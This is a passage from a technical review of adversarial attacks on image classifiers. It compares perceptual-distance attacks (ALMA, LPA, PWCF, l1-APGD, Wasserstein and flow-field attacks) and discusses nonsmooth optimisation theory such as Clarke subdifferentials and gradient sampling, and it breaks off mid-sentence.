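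For CIEDE2000, the only earlier attack was PerC-AL, with medians between 0.72 and 6.12 after 1,000 iterations. We can learn little about the algorithms from that comparison, because Rony and colleagues found that PerC-AL's code computed CIEDE2000 and its gradients wrongly. A fairer comparison is with the penalty attack they built by putting CIEDE2000 into Carlini and Wagner's objective. It came close to ALMA on the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with medians of 2.12 and 1.63, but needed more than six times as many passes through the network. On the ordinary ImageNet model, its median was much higher, at 0.80 against ALMA's 0.13.

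The results for LPIPS are less favourable to ALMA. They are again medians multiplied by 100, with 1,000 iterations for ALMA.

| Model | Carlini–Wagner penalty | LPA with binary search | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.32 | 4.81 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 0.50 | 5.06 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_2$ | 0.64 | 6.42 | 1.82 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 2.39 | 5.02 | 0.24 |
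| ImageNet, trained against $\ell_2$ | 2.22 | 6.83 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 1.68 | 5.66 | 2.11 |

The old penalty attack found closer images than ALMA on all four adversarially trained models, on one of them by a factor of nearly three. It used about seven to eight times as many passes there, so ALMA's advantage on these models is speed. ALMA's median distances on them are larger than the change an attacker needs.

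LPA does worst throughout, but it was built for a fixed budget, so Rony and colleagues had to search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. They also seem to have shortened its runs. The whole search took about 1,100 passes per image, while a single run at Laidlaw and colleagues' test settings takes 200 gradient steps. That would allow only five or six full runs, too few to narrow a budget of 0.5 down to the stated precision of 0.001.

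Rony and colleagues had no baseline for SSIM because they knew of no gradient-based attack on it. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) soon proposed SSIM-based attacks, and reported that they produced better-looking images than the elastic net attack, a strong $\ell_1$ method, with similar or higher success rates.

### Smoothness and guarantees

None of these papers states a smoothness condition on the distance. PPGD and LPA tacitly rely on one, since both treat LPIPS as linear over each step. This approximation is rough for LPA's first steps, whose LPIPS length is the whole budget. PPGD's formula also requires $J^\top J to be invertible, which it isn't if some small change to the pixels leaves every feature unchanged to first order. Both attacks avoid the kink of LPIPS at the original image by starting from a noisy copy.

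Rony and colleagues require a continuous slope only of $P$, and place no conditions on the distance or the network. In practice, ALMA needs a gradient at each image it visits and steps of a reasonable size. The conversion to CIELAB could have violated the second condition because it takes cube roots, whose slope grows without limit near zero, but the colour standard switches to a straight line for very dark colours. CIEDE2000 still jumps between opposite hues, so it fails the continuity condition that Liang and colleagues set for their solver. ALMA nevertheless attacked it successfully on practically every image, so gradient steps can work despite rare jumps, though no theorem covers this case.

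Liang and colleagues object that penalty methods don't guarantee a solution that satisfies the constraints. This matters less than it seems for a single attack, because one pass through the network shows whether the image fools the model and how far it is from the original. ALMA returns only images that fool the model. LPA's final projection enforces the distance budget but can also undo the misclassification, so the attack may not produce an adversarial image.

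The lack of any stopping test is a more serious weakness. ALMA deliberately omits the convergence test of the textbook method it is based on, so that every run has a fixed length, and LPA's schedule is fixed too. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$, ALMA's median LPIPS distance after 100 iterations was nearly seven times its value after 1,000, and nothing in its output shows this. PWCF's stationarity measure could flag such an unfinished run, but not whether a different attack would find a closer image. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their attack can get stuck at a poor solution, and restart it from several random points.

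### Who first minimised LPIPS

In 2020, Rony and colleagues posed the min-radius problem with a perceptual distance and attacked six models with two methods that minimise LPIPS directly. PWCF was therefore not the first method for this problem, although Liang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no earlier work on it. Their claim that no earlier work had handled general distances in both forms of the problem is better supported, because ALMA addresses only the min-radius form. The difference is small in practice, since the smallest successful distance also determines whether an attack succeeds at any given budget.

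*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already used LPIPS to measure attacks. It combined pixel changes with spatial warps, varied the limits on each, and recorded the resulting accuracy, LPIPS and SSIM. Looser limits made attacks stronger but more visible, and the aim was to find limits that gave strong attacks with little visible distortion. The paper used LPIPS to choose between perturbation models, whereas ALMA's optimiser follows the gradient of LPIPS.

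### Recent penalty attacks

*DASH* (2025) is a recent attack that trades success against visibility in a single objective. It builds on existing $\ell_p$ attacks. At each stage it runs several of them, blends their outputs with learned weights, and passes the blend to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimising the sum of a misclassification term and a perceptual distortion term. The perceptual term is used only to set the weights, and the underlying attacks keep their fast projections. Compared with AdvAD, another recent perceptual attack, DASH raised the success rate by 20.63% and improved LPIPS by about 0.015.

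*IAP* (2025) hides an adversarial patch, a change confined to one region of the picture, by adding a weighted distance term to its objective. It tests different weights on a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, and reports the success rate alongside SSIM, LPIPS and other measures of visibility. The researcher still has to tune the weight, as Carlini and Wagner tuned $c$.

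## The case for an algorithm built for each perturbation model

PWCF and the penalty attacks both use the gradient of the distance, so they must handle points where the distance isn't differentiable. An algorithm designed for one perturbation model can often avoid that gradient. Projected gradient descent, for instance, takes gradients only of the loss, so the kinks of the $\ell_1$ norm don't affect it. It handles the distance through a projection, which a program can compute by sorting and subtracting. Such methods are also much faster than PWCF on the max-loss form.

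### Projection inside the pixel box

A projected attack must stay within the distance budget and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The easy way is to enforce these limits in sequence, for instance by projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping each pixel to the valid range. Depending on the norm, the result may not be the nearest allowed image.

For $\ell_\infty$ it does. Both limits apply to each pixel separately, so they merge into a single interval for the change $\delta_i$,

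$$\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i) \le \delta_i \le \min(\varepsilon, 1 - x_i) ,$$

and clipping in either order gives the same result as clipping to this interval. Liang and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that for $\ell_2$ both orders give an allowed image, but in general not the nearest one.

For example, two pixels might have values 0.20 and 0.86, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A gradient step would change them by $(0.60, 0.80)$. This change has length 1, which exceeds the budget, and the second pixel can rise by only 0.14 before it reaches the maximum value of 1.

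| Method | Resulting change | Length | Distance from the proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.30, 0.14) | 0.33 | 0.725 |
| Box, then ball | (0.487, 0.114) | 0.50 | 0.696 |
| True projection | (0.48, 0.14) | 0.50 | 0.671 |

Projecting onto the ball first halves both changes. Clipping to the box then removes most of the second change, which leaves a third of the budget unused. The true projection instead multiplies the proposed change by 0.8, giving $(0.48, 0.64)$, and then clips it. A program can find this factor by trying values until the clipped change has length 0.5. Liang and colleagues observed that clipping to the box before projecting onto the ball gives a much better approximation in practice, and AutoAttack's version of APGD uses that order.

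Clipping does more damage under $\ell_1$, as Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed. Projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the size of every change, stopping at zero, so that the total meets the budget. Suppose two pixels have values 0.90 and 0.30, the budget is 0.5 and the proposed change is $(0.60, 0.50)$. Subtracting 0.30 from each gives $(0.30, 0.20)$. The first pixel can rise by only 0.10, so clipping leaves $(0.10, 0.20)$, a total of 0.30. The exact projection allows for the clipping when it chooses $\lambda$:

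$$\sum_i \max\{0, \ \min\{|w_i| - \lambda, \ h_i\}\} = \varepsilon ,$$

where $w_i$ is the proposed change and $h_i$ is the room that pixel $i$ has in that direction. Here $\lambda = 0.10$ gives $(0.10, 0.40)$, which uses the whole budget.

Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection is at least as far from the original image as the clipped one, and strictly farther under mild conditions. Older $\ell_1$ attacks therefore missed part of the allowed set. The exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute than the plain $\ell_1$ projection, since both running times grow as $n \log n$. The pixel limits matter most for $\ell_1$ because its budget is large. A budget of 12 lets an attacker move a dozen values from 0 to 1, so many proposed changes would exceed the limits.

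The box also changes the best direction for a step. Under $\ell_1$ alone, the steepest step puts the whole budget into the pixel value with the largest slope. But no value can change by more than 1, so most of a budget of 12 has to go to other values. Croce and Hein calculate that the steepest step within the box changes more than 24 values on average for a random image. Their attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, changes a fifth of all values in each step at first, then gradually fewer. It runs the first 60% of its iterations in balls of three times and then twice the allowed radius, and the rest within the allowed radius.

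Croce and Hein compared attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 12 models, with an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 and mostly 100 iterations. $\ell_1$-APGD left the lowest accuracy on 11 of the models. On a model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, it left 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, an older projected attack, and 45.2% for ALMA, which follows the gradient of the distance. With about 1,000 iterations for each method, the gap between $\ell_1$-APGD and ALMA narrowed, to 24.2% against 32.4%. Giving SLIDE the exact projection improved it only slightly, which suggests that $\ell_1$-APGD's adaptive steps contribute more to its advantage than the projection does.

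$\ell_1$-APGD also made training against $\ell_1$ attacks practical. Earlier attempts with PGD had produced a model with less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. Training with ten steps of $\ell_1$-APGD gave 60.3% robust accuracy under an $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next-best model.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adapts the exact projection to a different perturbation model, an $\ell_1$ budget with a cap on the change to any single value. The cap only narrows the interval for each value, so a one-dimensional search for $\lambda$ still works. Across 18 combinations of attack, data and ordinarily trained model, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success with caps of 32/255 or less.

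They also measured how much less often attacks succeed when the cap is applied only at the end. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, they ran FMN-$\ell_1$, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. It succeeded on 91.9% of images when it projected during the search, but on only 3.8% when they ran it without the cap and clipped the final image. For $\ell_1$-APGD the figures were 92.2% and 46.7%. These gaps are much larger than those in Croce and Hein's tests because the optimiser can't shift the lost change to other pixels when the clipping happens after the search.

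An attack with an exact projection can still miss adversarial examples. On an ImageNet vision transformer, $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbed image allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect optimiser would succeed at least as often without the cap.

### Projected Sinkhorn for Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein ball has no projection formula. Let $\tilde x$ be the image after a gradient step. The nearest image $z$ in the ball around $x$ solves

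$$\min_{z, \, \Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2} \|\tilde x - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\Pi$ is again the plan for moving brightness and $C$ its cost. To make this fast enough for an attack, Wong and colleagues added an entropy term, $\gamma \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij}$, to the objective. With this term, the best plan always has the form

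$$\Pi_{ij} = a_i \, b_j \, e^{-\psi C_{ij}} ,$$

with one positive number $a_i$ for each pixel that sends brightness, one positive number $b_j$ for each pixel that receives it, and a single price $\psi$ for moving it. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, 2,049 unknowns replace about a million. The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, adjusts them in turn.

1. Choose each $a_i$ so that the brightness leaving pixel $i$, counting any that stays in place, adds up to $x_i$.
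2. Choose each $b_j$ so that the brightness arriving at pixel $j$ adds up to $z_j = \tilde x_j - \gamma \log b_j$.
3. Take a Newton step on the price $\psi$, which raises it if the plan costs more than the budget and lowers it if the plan costs less.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle, and return $z$.

Wong and colleagues also let brightness move only within a 5-by-5 square around each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a projection then took 30 to 40 rounds, at about 0.02 seconds per round for 100 images.

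The entropy term reduces accuracy because it favours plans that spread brightness widely. An exponential is never zero, so every pixel that isn't black sends some brightness to every other pixel within reach. These moves use up the budget without bringing $z$ closer to $\tilde x$. The result is still an allowed image, as Wong and colleagues point out, but it lies too close to the original.

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* measures the error of projected Sinkhorn on two random 400-pixel images that are 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them 0.5 apart. Projected Sinkhorn left them 0.267 apart with a strong entropy term and 0.437 apart with the weakest one that worked, which needed 205 rounds instead of 28. A ball of radius 1 already contains the image, so projection shouldn't move it, but projected Sinkhorn left the two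 images between 0.356 and 0.555 apart. In an attack, this pull towards the original can cancel small gradient steps, so the search makes little progress.

Two groups published corrections in 2020. Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term and built the upper limit on pixel values into the projection, with an extra unknown for each pixel. Wong and colleagues had instead clipped pixels after projecting, which can push an image back out of the Wasserstein ball. The clipping rarely mattered while the attack used less than half its budget, but with stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

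That change alone did not strengthen the attack. On an ordinary MNIST model, the average radius needed to fool it rose from 0.443 to 0.460. Hu and colleagues then took larger steps and followed the gradient itself instead of only its signs, and the average fell to 0.135. The run took 38 minutes, against 34 for the original attack. On the CIFAR-10 model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks, the original attack left 82% accuracy at one mid-range radius. Larger steps reduced this to 55%, and the new direction reduced it to 20%.

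### Searching over transport plans

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* removes the approximation by searching over plans instead of images:

$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \ell\big(y, f_\theta(\Pi^\top \mathbf{1})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi \mathbf{1} = x, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \delta .$$

Here $\Pi^\top \mathbf{1}$ is the image that the plan produces, and $\delta$ is the budget $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the original image's total brightness. The attack never computes or differentiates the Wasserstein distance. That distance is the lowest transport cost of any plan that produces the image, so if one such plan is within the budget, the image is too.

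The remaining constraints are linear, and a program can project onto them by searching for one number, a penalty per unit of transport. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6, which can stay or move to a neighbour, and each unit moved counts as 1 unit of transport. A gradient step proposes that 0.5 stay and 0.5 move, written $(0.5, 0.5)$. With a penalty of zero, the program subtracts 0.2 from each amount so that they add up to 0.6. The result is $(0.3, 0.3)$, with a transport of 0.3. If the transport limit is 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 first lowers the second amount to 0.3, and subtracting 0.1 from each then gives $(0.4, 0.2)$, which meets the limit exactly. On real images the search typically took 15 rounds.

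The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. At each iteration it finds the allowed plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then takes a weighted average of that plan and the current one, which is always another allowed plan. It still needs a weak entropy term, because the best plan for a linear loss may not be unique and can change completely after a tiny change in the gradient. SAIF, a 2025 attack, is also based on Frank–Wolfe and, according to Shirian and colleagues, optimises an $\ell_1$-limited mask together with an $\ell_\infty$-limited perturbation.

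The table gives the accuracy that each method left on Wong and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original entropy setting | 93.0% | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, weakest entropy term that worked | 89.9% | 65.6% |
| PGD with exact projection | 30.3% | 3.4% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 33.5% | 3.7% |

The comparison, if anything, favours projected Sinkhorn, because only the new attacks had to return valid pixel values. They do this with one more projection at the end, since plain clipping would remove brightness and leave the distance undefined. Without this final projection, PGD would have left 0.2% accuracy at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10, a round of the exact projection was five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn. On the first 100 ImageNet validation images, both new attacks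 left 7% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, while projected Sinkhorn left 38.1%.

### Searching over a transformation's parameters

If the perturbation model is a transformation $T_\eta$, the attack adjusts the parameters $\eta$. By the chain rule, the gradient it needs is

$$\nabla_\eta \, \ell\big(y, f_\theta(T_\eta(x))\big) = \Big( \frac{\partial T_\eta(x)}{\partial \eta} \Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} \, \ell\big(y, f_\theta(x')\big) , \qquad x' = T_\eta(x) .$$

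The formula contains the derivatives of the transformation and of the loss, but no distance between $x$ and $x'$, so that distance can be discontinuous or not defined at all.

The transformation itself does need a useful gradient. Suppose a warp reads a pixel's new value from a point $s$ pixels to its right, where the pixel's own value is 0.5 and its right-hand neighbour's is 0.6. Interpolation gives $0.5 + 0.1s$. If the loss rises by 3 per unit of pixel value, it rises by 0.3 per pixel of displacement, which gives the attack a direction to follow. If the warp rounded to the nearest pixel instead, the value would stay at 0.5 for every $s$ below one half, so the gradient would be zero and give the attack no direction.

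Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced the flow-field attack StAdv. For every pixel it interpolates between the four nearest pixels, and it chooses the displacements $f$ by minimising

$$g(x') + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \|f(p) - f(q)\|_2 ,$$

where $g$ is the misclassification term from Carlini and Wagner's attack, $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$, and $\tau = 0.05$. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently. It ignores any movement they share, so sliding the whole picture sideways costs nothing.

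This penalty is not differentiable wherever two neighbouring pixels move by the same amount, which includes the unwarped image. A transformation attack therefore avoids differentiating the distance between images, but still has to differentiate the size of its parameters if it penalises that size. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless minimised the sum with limited-memory BFGS, and made models choose a particular wrong label in at least 99.95% of attempts on three MNIST models, and in 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 models. StAdv has no fixed budget, so these rates show that such warps exist but not how large they have to be.

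*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, in Xiao and colleagues' human study, the warped images looked more like the originals than those from the fast gradient sign method or Carlini and Wagner's attack. But a small penalty doesn't guarantee a smooth warp. In the experiments of *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), flow attacks tended to shuffle pixels within small regions instead of deforming the object's shape, whatever the value of $\tau$. That paper replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the flow, and *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) likewise maximises the loss over a restricted set of flows. If the limit applies to each displacement separately, the attack can enforce it by clipping and doesn't need the gradient of the flow's size.

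Laidlaw and Feizi's 2019 attack adjusts a colour map instead of a warp. The gradient reaches the map through its interpolation weights. In a greyscale example, suppose the map interpolates between adjustable outputs for the inputs 0.4 and 0.6, and the picture has two pixels, with values 0.45 and 0.50. The output for 0.4 has a weight of 0.75 in the first pixel and 0.5 in the second. If the loss has slopes of 2 and −1 with respect to the two pixels, its slope with respect to that output is $0.75 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. Its slope with respect to the output for 0.6 is $0.25 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$.

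The attack therefore raises the output for 0.4 by up to the budget and leaves the other output unchanged, so both pixels become lighter. The number of parameters depends on the grid of colours, not the size of the picture.

An attacker doesn't need gradients if the perturbation has very few parameters. Trying every combination of 11 angles, 11 horizontal shifts and 11 vertical shifts takes 1,331 passes through the network and works even if the program rounds to whole pixels.

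### Does each new distance need new mathematics?

The history of Wasserstein attacks supports Liang and colleagues' objection that a new distance usually needs a new algorithm. Getting from the first projection to an exact one took three papers in 18 months, and in the meantime a weak optimiser made models look much more robust than they were.

A general solver would not necessarily have done better. PWCF would have to solve a transport problem at every step to obtain the Wasserstein distance and its slope. Treating the transport plan as a variable would avoid this, but even a CIFAR-10 plan restricted to 5-by-5 squares has $25 \times 3072 = 76{,}800$ entries. That is about five times the 15,000 variables that PyGRANSO's limited-memory option fitted into 14 gigabytes. Liang and colleagues did not test PWCF on this distance.

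The objection is also weaker for their own examples, $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$, because projection onto these balls splits into one small equation per pixel. For a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$, the new size $t$ of a pixel's change solves

$$t + \mu \, t^{p-1} = |w_i| ,$$

and the program then reduces $t$ to $h_i$ if it exceeds the room available. A one-dimensional search finds the $\mu$ at which the total meets the budget. This takes more computation than the $\ell_1$ projection, but the same few lines of code cover every finite $p$ above 1 and respect the pixel limits exactly.

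Transformations need the least new mathematics. The user writes the warp or colour map as ordinary code, and automatic differentiation computes the gradients. PWCF offers the same convenience for distances. However, a search over a transformation's parameters covers only the images that the transformation can produce.

The objection is strongest for LPIPS. Nobody has found a set of simple parameters that generates exactly the images inside the LPIPS ball, and PPGD's approximations have to differentiate the same network features that a general solver would.

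## Whether differentiability almost everywhere is enough

Liang and colleagues offer PWCF for any distance that has a gradient at almost every image. The attack has to keep running where the gradient is missing or useless, and it should converge to a stationary point where the image is a strong attack. A gradient at almost every image guarantees none of this. Researchers can prove that certain algorithms converge under somewhat stronger conditions, which most distances in use satisfy, but the algorithm inside PWCF isn't one of them.

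### A continuous function that rises with zero slope

The Cantor function takes inputs between 0 and 1.

1. On the middle third, from 1/3 to 2/3, it equals 1/2.
2. On the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, it equals 1/4 and 3/4.
3. On the middle thirds of the next four pieces, it equals 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.
4. The construction continues without end, and continuity fixes the values at the points left over.

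The flat stretches have total length $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{9} + \frac{4}{27} + \dots = 1$. The slope is therefore zero at almost every point, yet the function rises from 0 to 1 without a jump.

If the loss depends on one pixel through the Cantor function, it is 0.5 when the pixel value is 0.5, and the attacker could double it by moving the pixel to 1. But the slope is zero at 0.5 and at almost any random starting point, so a gradient attack started there never moves. The Cantor function also meets the stricter condition that Curtis and colleagues set for GRANSO, because it is continuous and its slope is constant on every flat stretch.

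Nobody would choose the Cantor function as a loss, but rounding pixel values creates a similar staircase with jumps. Removing the jumps would not be enough to link the slopes to the values, as the Cantor function shows. A function is absolutely continuous if adding up its slopes along any interval gives its total change over that interval. The Cantor function is not absolutely continuous, because its slopes add up to 0 while its value changes by 1.

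Assuming only absolute continuity, Lewis and Overton showed that their line search for BFGS produces ever smaller intervals containing steps that satisfy the Armijo and Wolfe conditions. They also proved that the search terminates for every semialgebraic function, meaning one that a finite number of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. This class excludes the Cantor function but includes ReLU networks, the margin loss and the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

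### Rademacher's theorem and the Clarke subdifferential

Being locally Lipschitz is a stronger condition than being differentiable almost everywhere. By Rademacher's theorem, every locally Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. The Cantor function also does, but it isn't locally Lipschitz. It rises by $1/2^k$ between 0 and $1/3^k$, so its average slope there is $1.5^k$, which grows without bound as $k$ increases.

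It also keeps the gradients near any point bounded, so they have limits, and these limits can replace the gradient at a kink. The Clarke subdifferential of $f$ at $x$ is

$$\partial f(x) = \operatorname{conv} \Big\{ \lim_{j \to \infty} \nabla f(y_j) \ : \ y_j \to x, \ f \text{ differentiable at every } y_j \Big\} ,$$

where conv, the convex hull, adds all weighted averages of the limits.

Suppose an attack has changed two pixels by 0.03 each, and $f$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change. At nearby points where one pixel has the larger change, the gradient is either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. The Clarke subdifferential is the line segment between these two vectors, $(a, 1-a)$ for $a$ between 0 and 1. It doesn't contain zero, so the point is not stationary. A step against its shortest vector, $(0.5, 0.5)$, moves both pixels back together and lowers the norm, while a step against $(1, 0)$ moves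 only the first pixel and leaves the norm at 0.03. At the unaltered image, the limits of nearby gradients are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their convex hull is a diamond that contains zero, so the unaltered image is a stationary point.

### How attacks land exactly on kinks

Many attacks clip pixels, which can put an optimiser exactly on a kink even though kinks have zero volume. Asl and Overton (2020), in *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions*, see no reason to expect an algorithm to hit a kink if it avoids exact line searches. Their argument works for steps that can end anywhere, but clipping sends a whole range of values to a single one. If a pixel has the value 0.99 and a random step changes it by between −0.03 and 0.03, a third of the possible results exceed 1, and clipping turns them all into exactly 1.

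Clipping can put the $\ell_1$ distance at a kink. If a pixel starts out white, an upward step takes it past 1 and clipping returns it to 1, so its change is exactly zero, where $\ell_1$ has its kink. The same happens when a downward step is applied to black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. Clipping can also create patches of identical pixels, which can produce ties in max pooling. Many networks use this operation, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values and has a kink wherever the two largest are equal.

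An attack that starts at the unaltered image, as ALMA does, also starts at a point that isn't random, and its distance has a kink exactly there. PWCF avoids most of this trouble with its random starts and folded pixel limits.

### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Software still returns a value at a kink. If $f$ is the larger of two smooth functions, then at a point where they are equal the program returns the gradient of one or the other, as Asl and Overton describe. Both gradients belong to the Clarke subdifferential, so either choice is harmless, but problems arise when a program combines several such choices.

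Let $f(x) = \operatorname{relu}(x) - \operatorname{relu}(-x)$, where $\operatorname{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. For positive $x$ the first term is $x$ and the second is 0, and for negative $x$ the first term is 0 and the second contributes $x$. So $f(x) = x$ everywhere, and its slope is 1. But standard libraries set the derivative of relu at 0 to 0, so automatic differentiation returns a slope of 0 at $x = 0$.

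1. It takes the slope of relu at zero to be 0, by convention.
2. The first term therefore contributes 0.
3. The second contributes $-0 \times (-1) = 0$, by the chain rule.
4. The total is 0.

The computed slope of 0 is wrong, and it isn't even in the Clarke subdifferential, which contains only 1. An attack that starts at $x = 0$ and follows this slope never moves. A library that used 1 as the slope of relu at zero would return 2.

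Bolte and Pauwels worked out when such outputs are usable, in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2019). They consider a map $D$ that assigns to every point a set of possible outputs. Besides some technical conditions, they require that along every absolutely continuous path $\gamma$,

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) = v^\top \dot\gamma(t) \quad \text{for every } v \in D(\gamma(t)) \text{ and almost every time } t .$$

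A map is a conservative field for $f$ if multiplying any of its outputs at each point on a path by the direction of travel, then adding up the products along the path, gives the true change in $f$.

In the example, if the slope of relu at zero can be anything from 0 to 1, then $D(0) = [0, 2]$ and $D(x) = \{1\}$ everywhere else. The wrong value at zero never changes the total accumulated along a path. If the path crosses zero at nonzero speed, it is there only for an instant, which adds nothing to the total. If it rests at zero, its speed is zero, so the equation holds for any value in $D(0)$.

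Conservative fields agree with the gradient almost everywhere and obey the sum and chain rules, which Clarke subdifferentials in general do not. Automatic differentiation of a program made from well-behaved pieces, such as ReLUs, maxima and smooth functions, therefore returns members of a conservative field. Bolte and Pauwels proved that gradient methods with suitably shrinking steps converge to points where the conservative field $D$ contains zero. Some of these points are artefacts, like $x = 0$ in the example. In later work they showed that a gradient method avoids these artefacts for almost every starting point and step size. This guarantee doesn't cover an attack that starts at the unaltered image, because that starting point isn't random. Adding a little random noise to the image before the first step restores the guarantee.

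The account also requires each piece to be locally Lipschitz, and the square root is not locally Lipschitz at zero. If a program computes LPIPS as the square root of a sum of squares, its gradient calculation at the unaltered image multiplies an infinite slope by zero, which produces the error values that can spoil an attack there. Coding the Euclidean length as one operation, with slope zero at the origin, solves this because the length itself is locally Lipschitz.

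### Converging to the wrong point with a gradient at every step

An optimiser can fail even if it never touches a kink. Asl and Overton (2019), in *Analysis of Limited-Memory BFGS on a Class of Nonsmooth Convex Functions*, discuss a family of functions that includes

$$f(u, v) = 4|u| + v .$$

It has no lower bound, since $v can decrease forever. Gradient descent can still converge if it starts at $(1, 0)$, where the gradient is $(4, 1)$, and uses an Armijo-Wolfe line search with Armijo constant 0.1. The Wolfe condition forces every step across the line $u = 0$, because the slope is constant up to that line. The Armijo condition limits the step length to about 0.48 times $|u|$. Each step therefore leaves $|u|$ at no more than 92% of its previous size and lowers $v$ by no more than $0.48|u|$. The decreases in $v$ are therefore bounded by a geometric series and add up to less than 6. The run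 converges to a point with $u = 0$ and $v$ above −6, even though every point it visits has a gradient.

In their 2020 paper, Asl and Overton call this behaviour typical of gradient descent with a line search. The older subgradient method avoids it with step sizes fixed in advance, such as $1/k$ at step $k$. On a convex function with a lower bound, such steps bring the values down to the minimum, though often very slowly. In the Stanford lecture slides *Non-convex Subgradient Descent*, Pilanci extends this convergence result to semialgebraic functions, including non-convex ones, provided the iterates stay bounded, and warns that it can fail for other functions. LPA and ALMA also use schedules instead of line searches, but their runs are short, and these theorems describe only what happens in the limit.

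### Gradient sampling

Gradient sampling adapts gradient descent to nonsmooth functions by using gradients at nearby points as well as at the current one. *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018), by the method's inventors, Burke, Lewis and Overton, and two colleagues, describes a standard version.

1. Draw random points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current one, at least one more than the number of variables, and compute the gradient at each.
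2. Find the shortest vector $g$ in the convex hull of these gradients and the current one.
3. If $g$ is shorter than a target $\nu$, reduce $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ and sample again.
4. Otherwise, move against $g$, with a line search to make sure that the function falls enough.

For $4|u| + v$, the gradients sampled on either side of the kink at $u = 0$ are $(4, 1)$ and $(-4, 1)$. The shortest vector in their convex hull is $(0, 1)$, so the next step decreases $v$ and leaves $u$ unchanged.

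The convergence theorem requires $f$ to be locally Lipschitz, and continuously differentiable on an open set $D$ of full measure, meaning that the set of points outside $D$ has zero volume. If the algorithm runs forever with $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ shrinking, then with probability one either $f$ decreases without bound or every cluster point is Clarke stationary. A cluster point is one that the iterates come arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

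For 12 years the published theorem had a weaker condition. Burke, Lewis and Overton's 2005 paper and Kiwiel's 2007 refinement assumed only that $D$ was open and dense. A set is dense if every neighbourhood of every point contains some of it. But their proofs relied on $D$ having full measure. *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* records that J. Portegies and T. Mitchell noticed the discrepancy.

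A function that is differentiable on an open dense set may not be differentiable almost everywhere, because an open dense set can be very small. For example, we can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length 0.05 around the first, 0.025 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. Together the intervals form an open set, which is dense between 0 and 1 because every stretch of that range contains a fraction. Their total length is at most 0.1, so a point chosen uniformly at random from between 0 and 1 misses them at least 90% of the time.

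Let $f(x)$ be the length of the part of $[0, x]$ that lies outside these intervals. This function is locally Lipschitz, since it never rises by more than $x$ does, and its gradient is zero throughout the open dense set. Yet it rises by at least 0.9 between 0 and 1.

The correction does not affect attacks on ReLU networks. The kinks of such a network lie on a finite number of flat pieces with zero volume, so the network is differentiable on an open set of full measure. The obstacle is still running time, since 400 steps on one CIFAR-10 image would take about 1.2 million backpropagations.

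### Constrained problems, with a proof and without one

SQP-GS, which Curtis and Overton published in 2012, extends gradient sampling to problems with constraints. At each step it draws a set $B_0$ of points for the objective and a set $B_i$ for each constraint, including the current point $x_k$ in each, and solves

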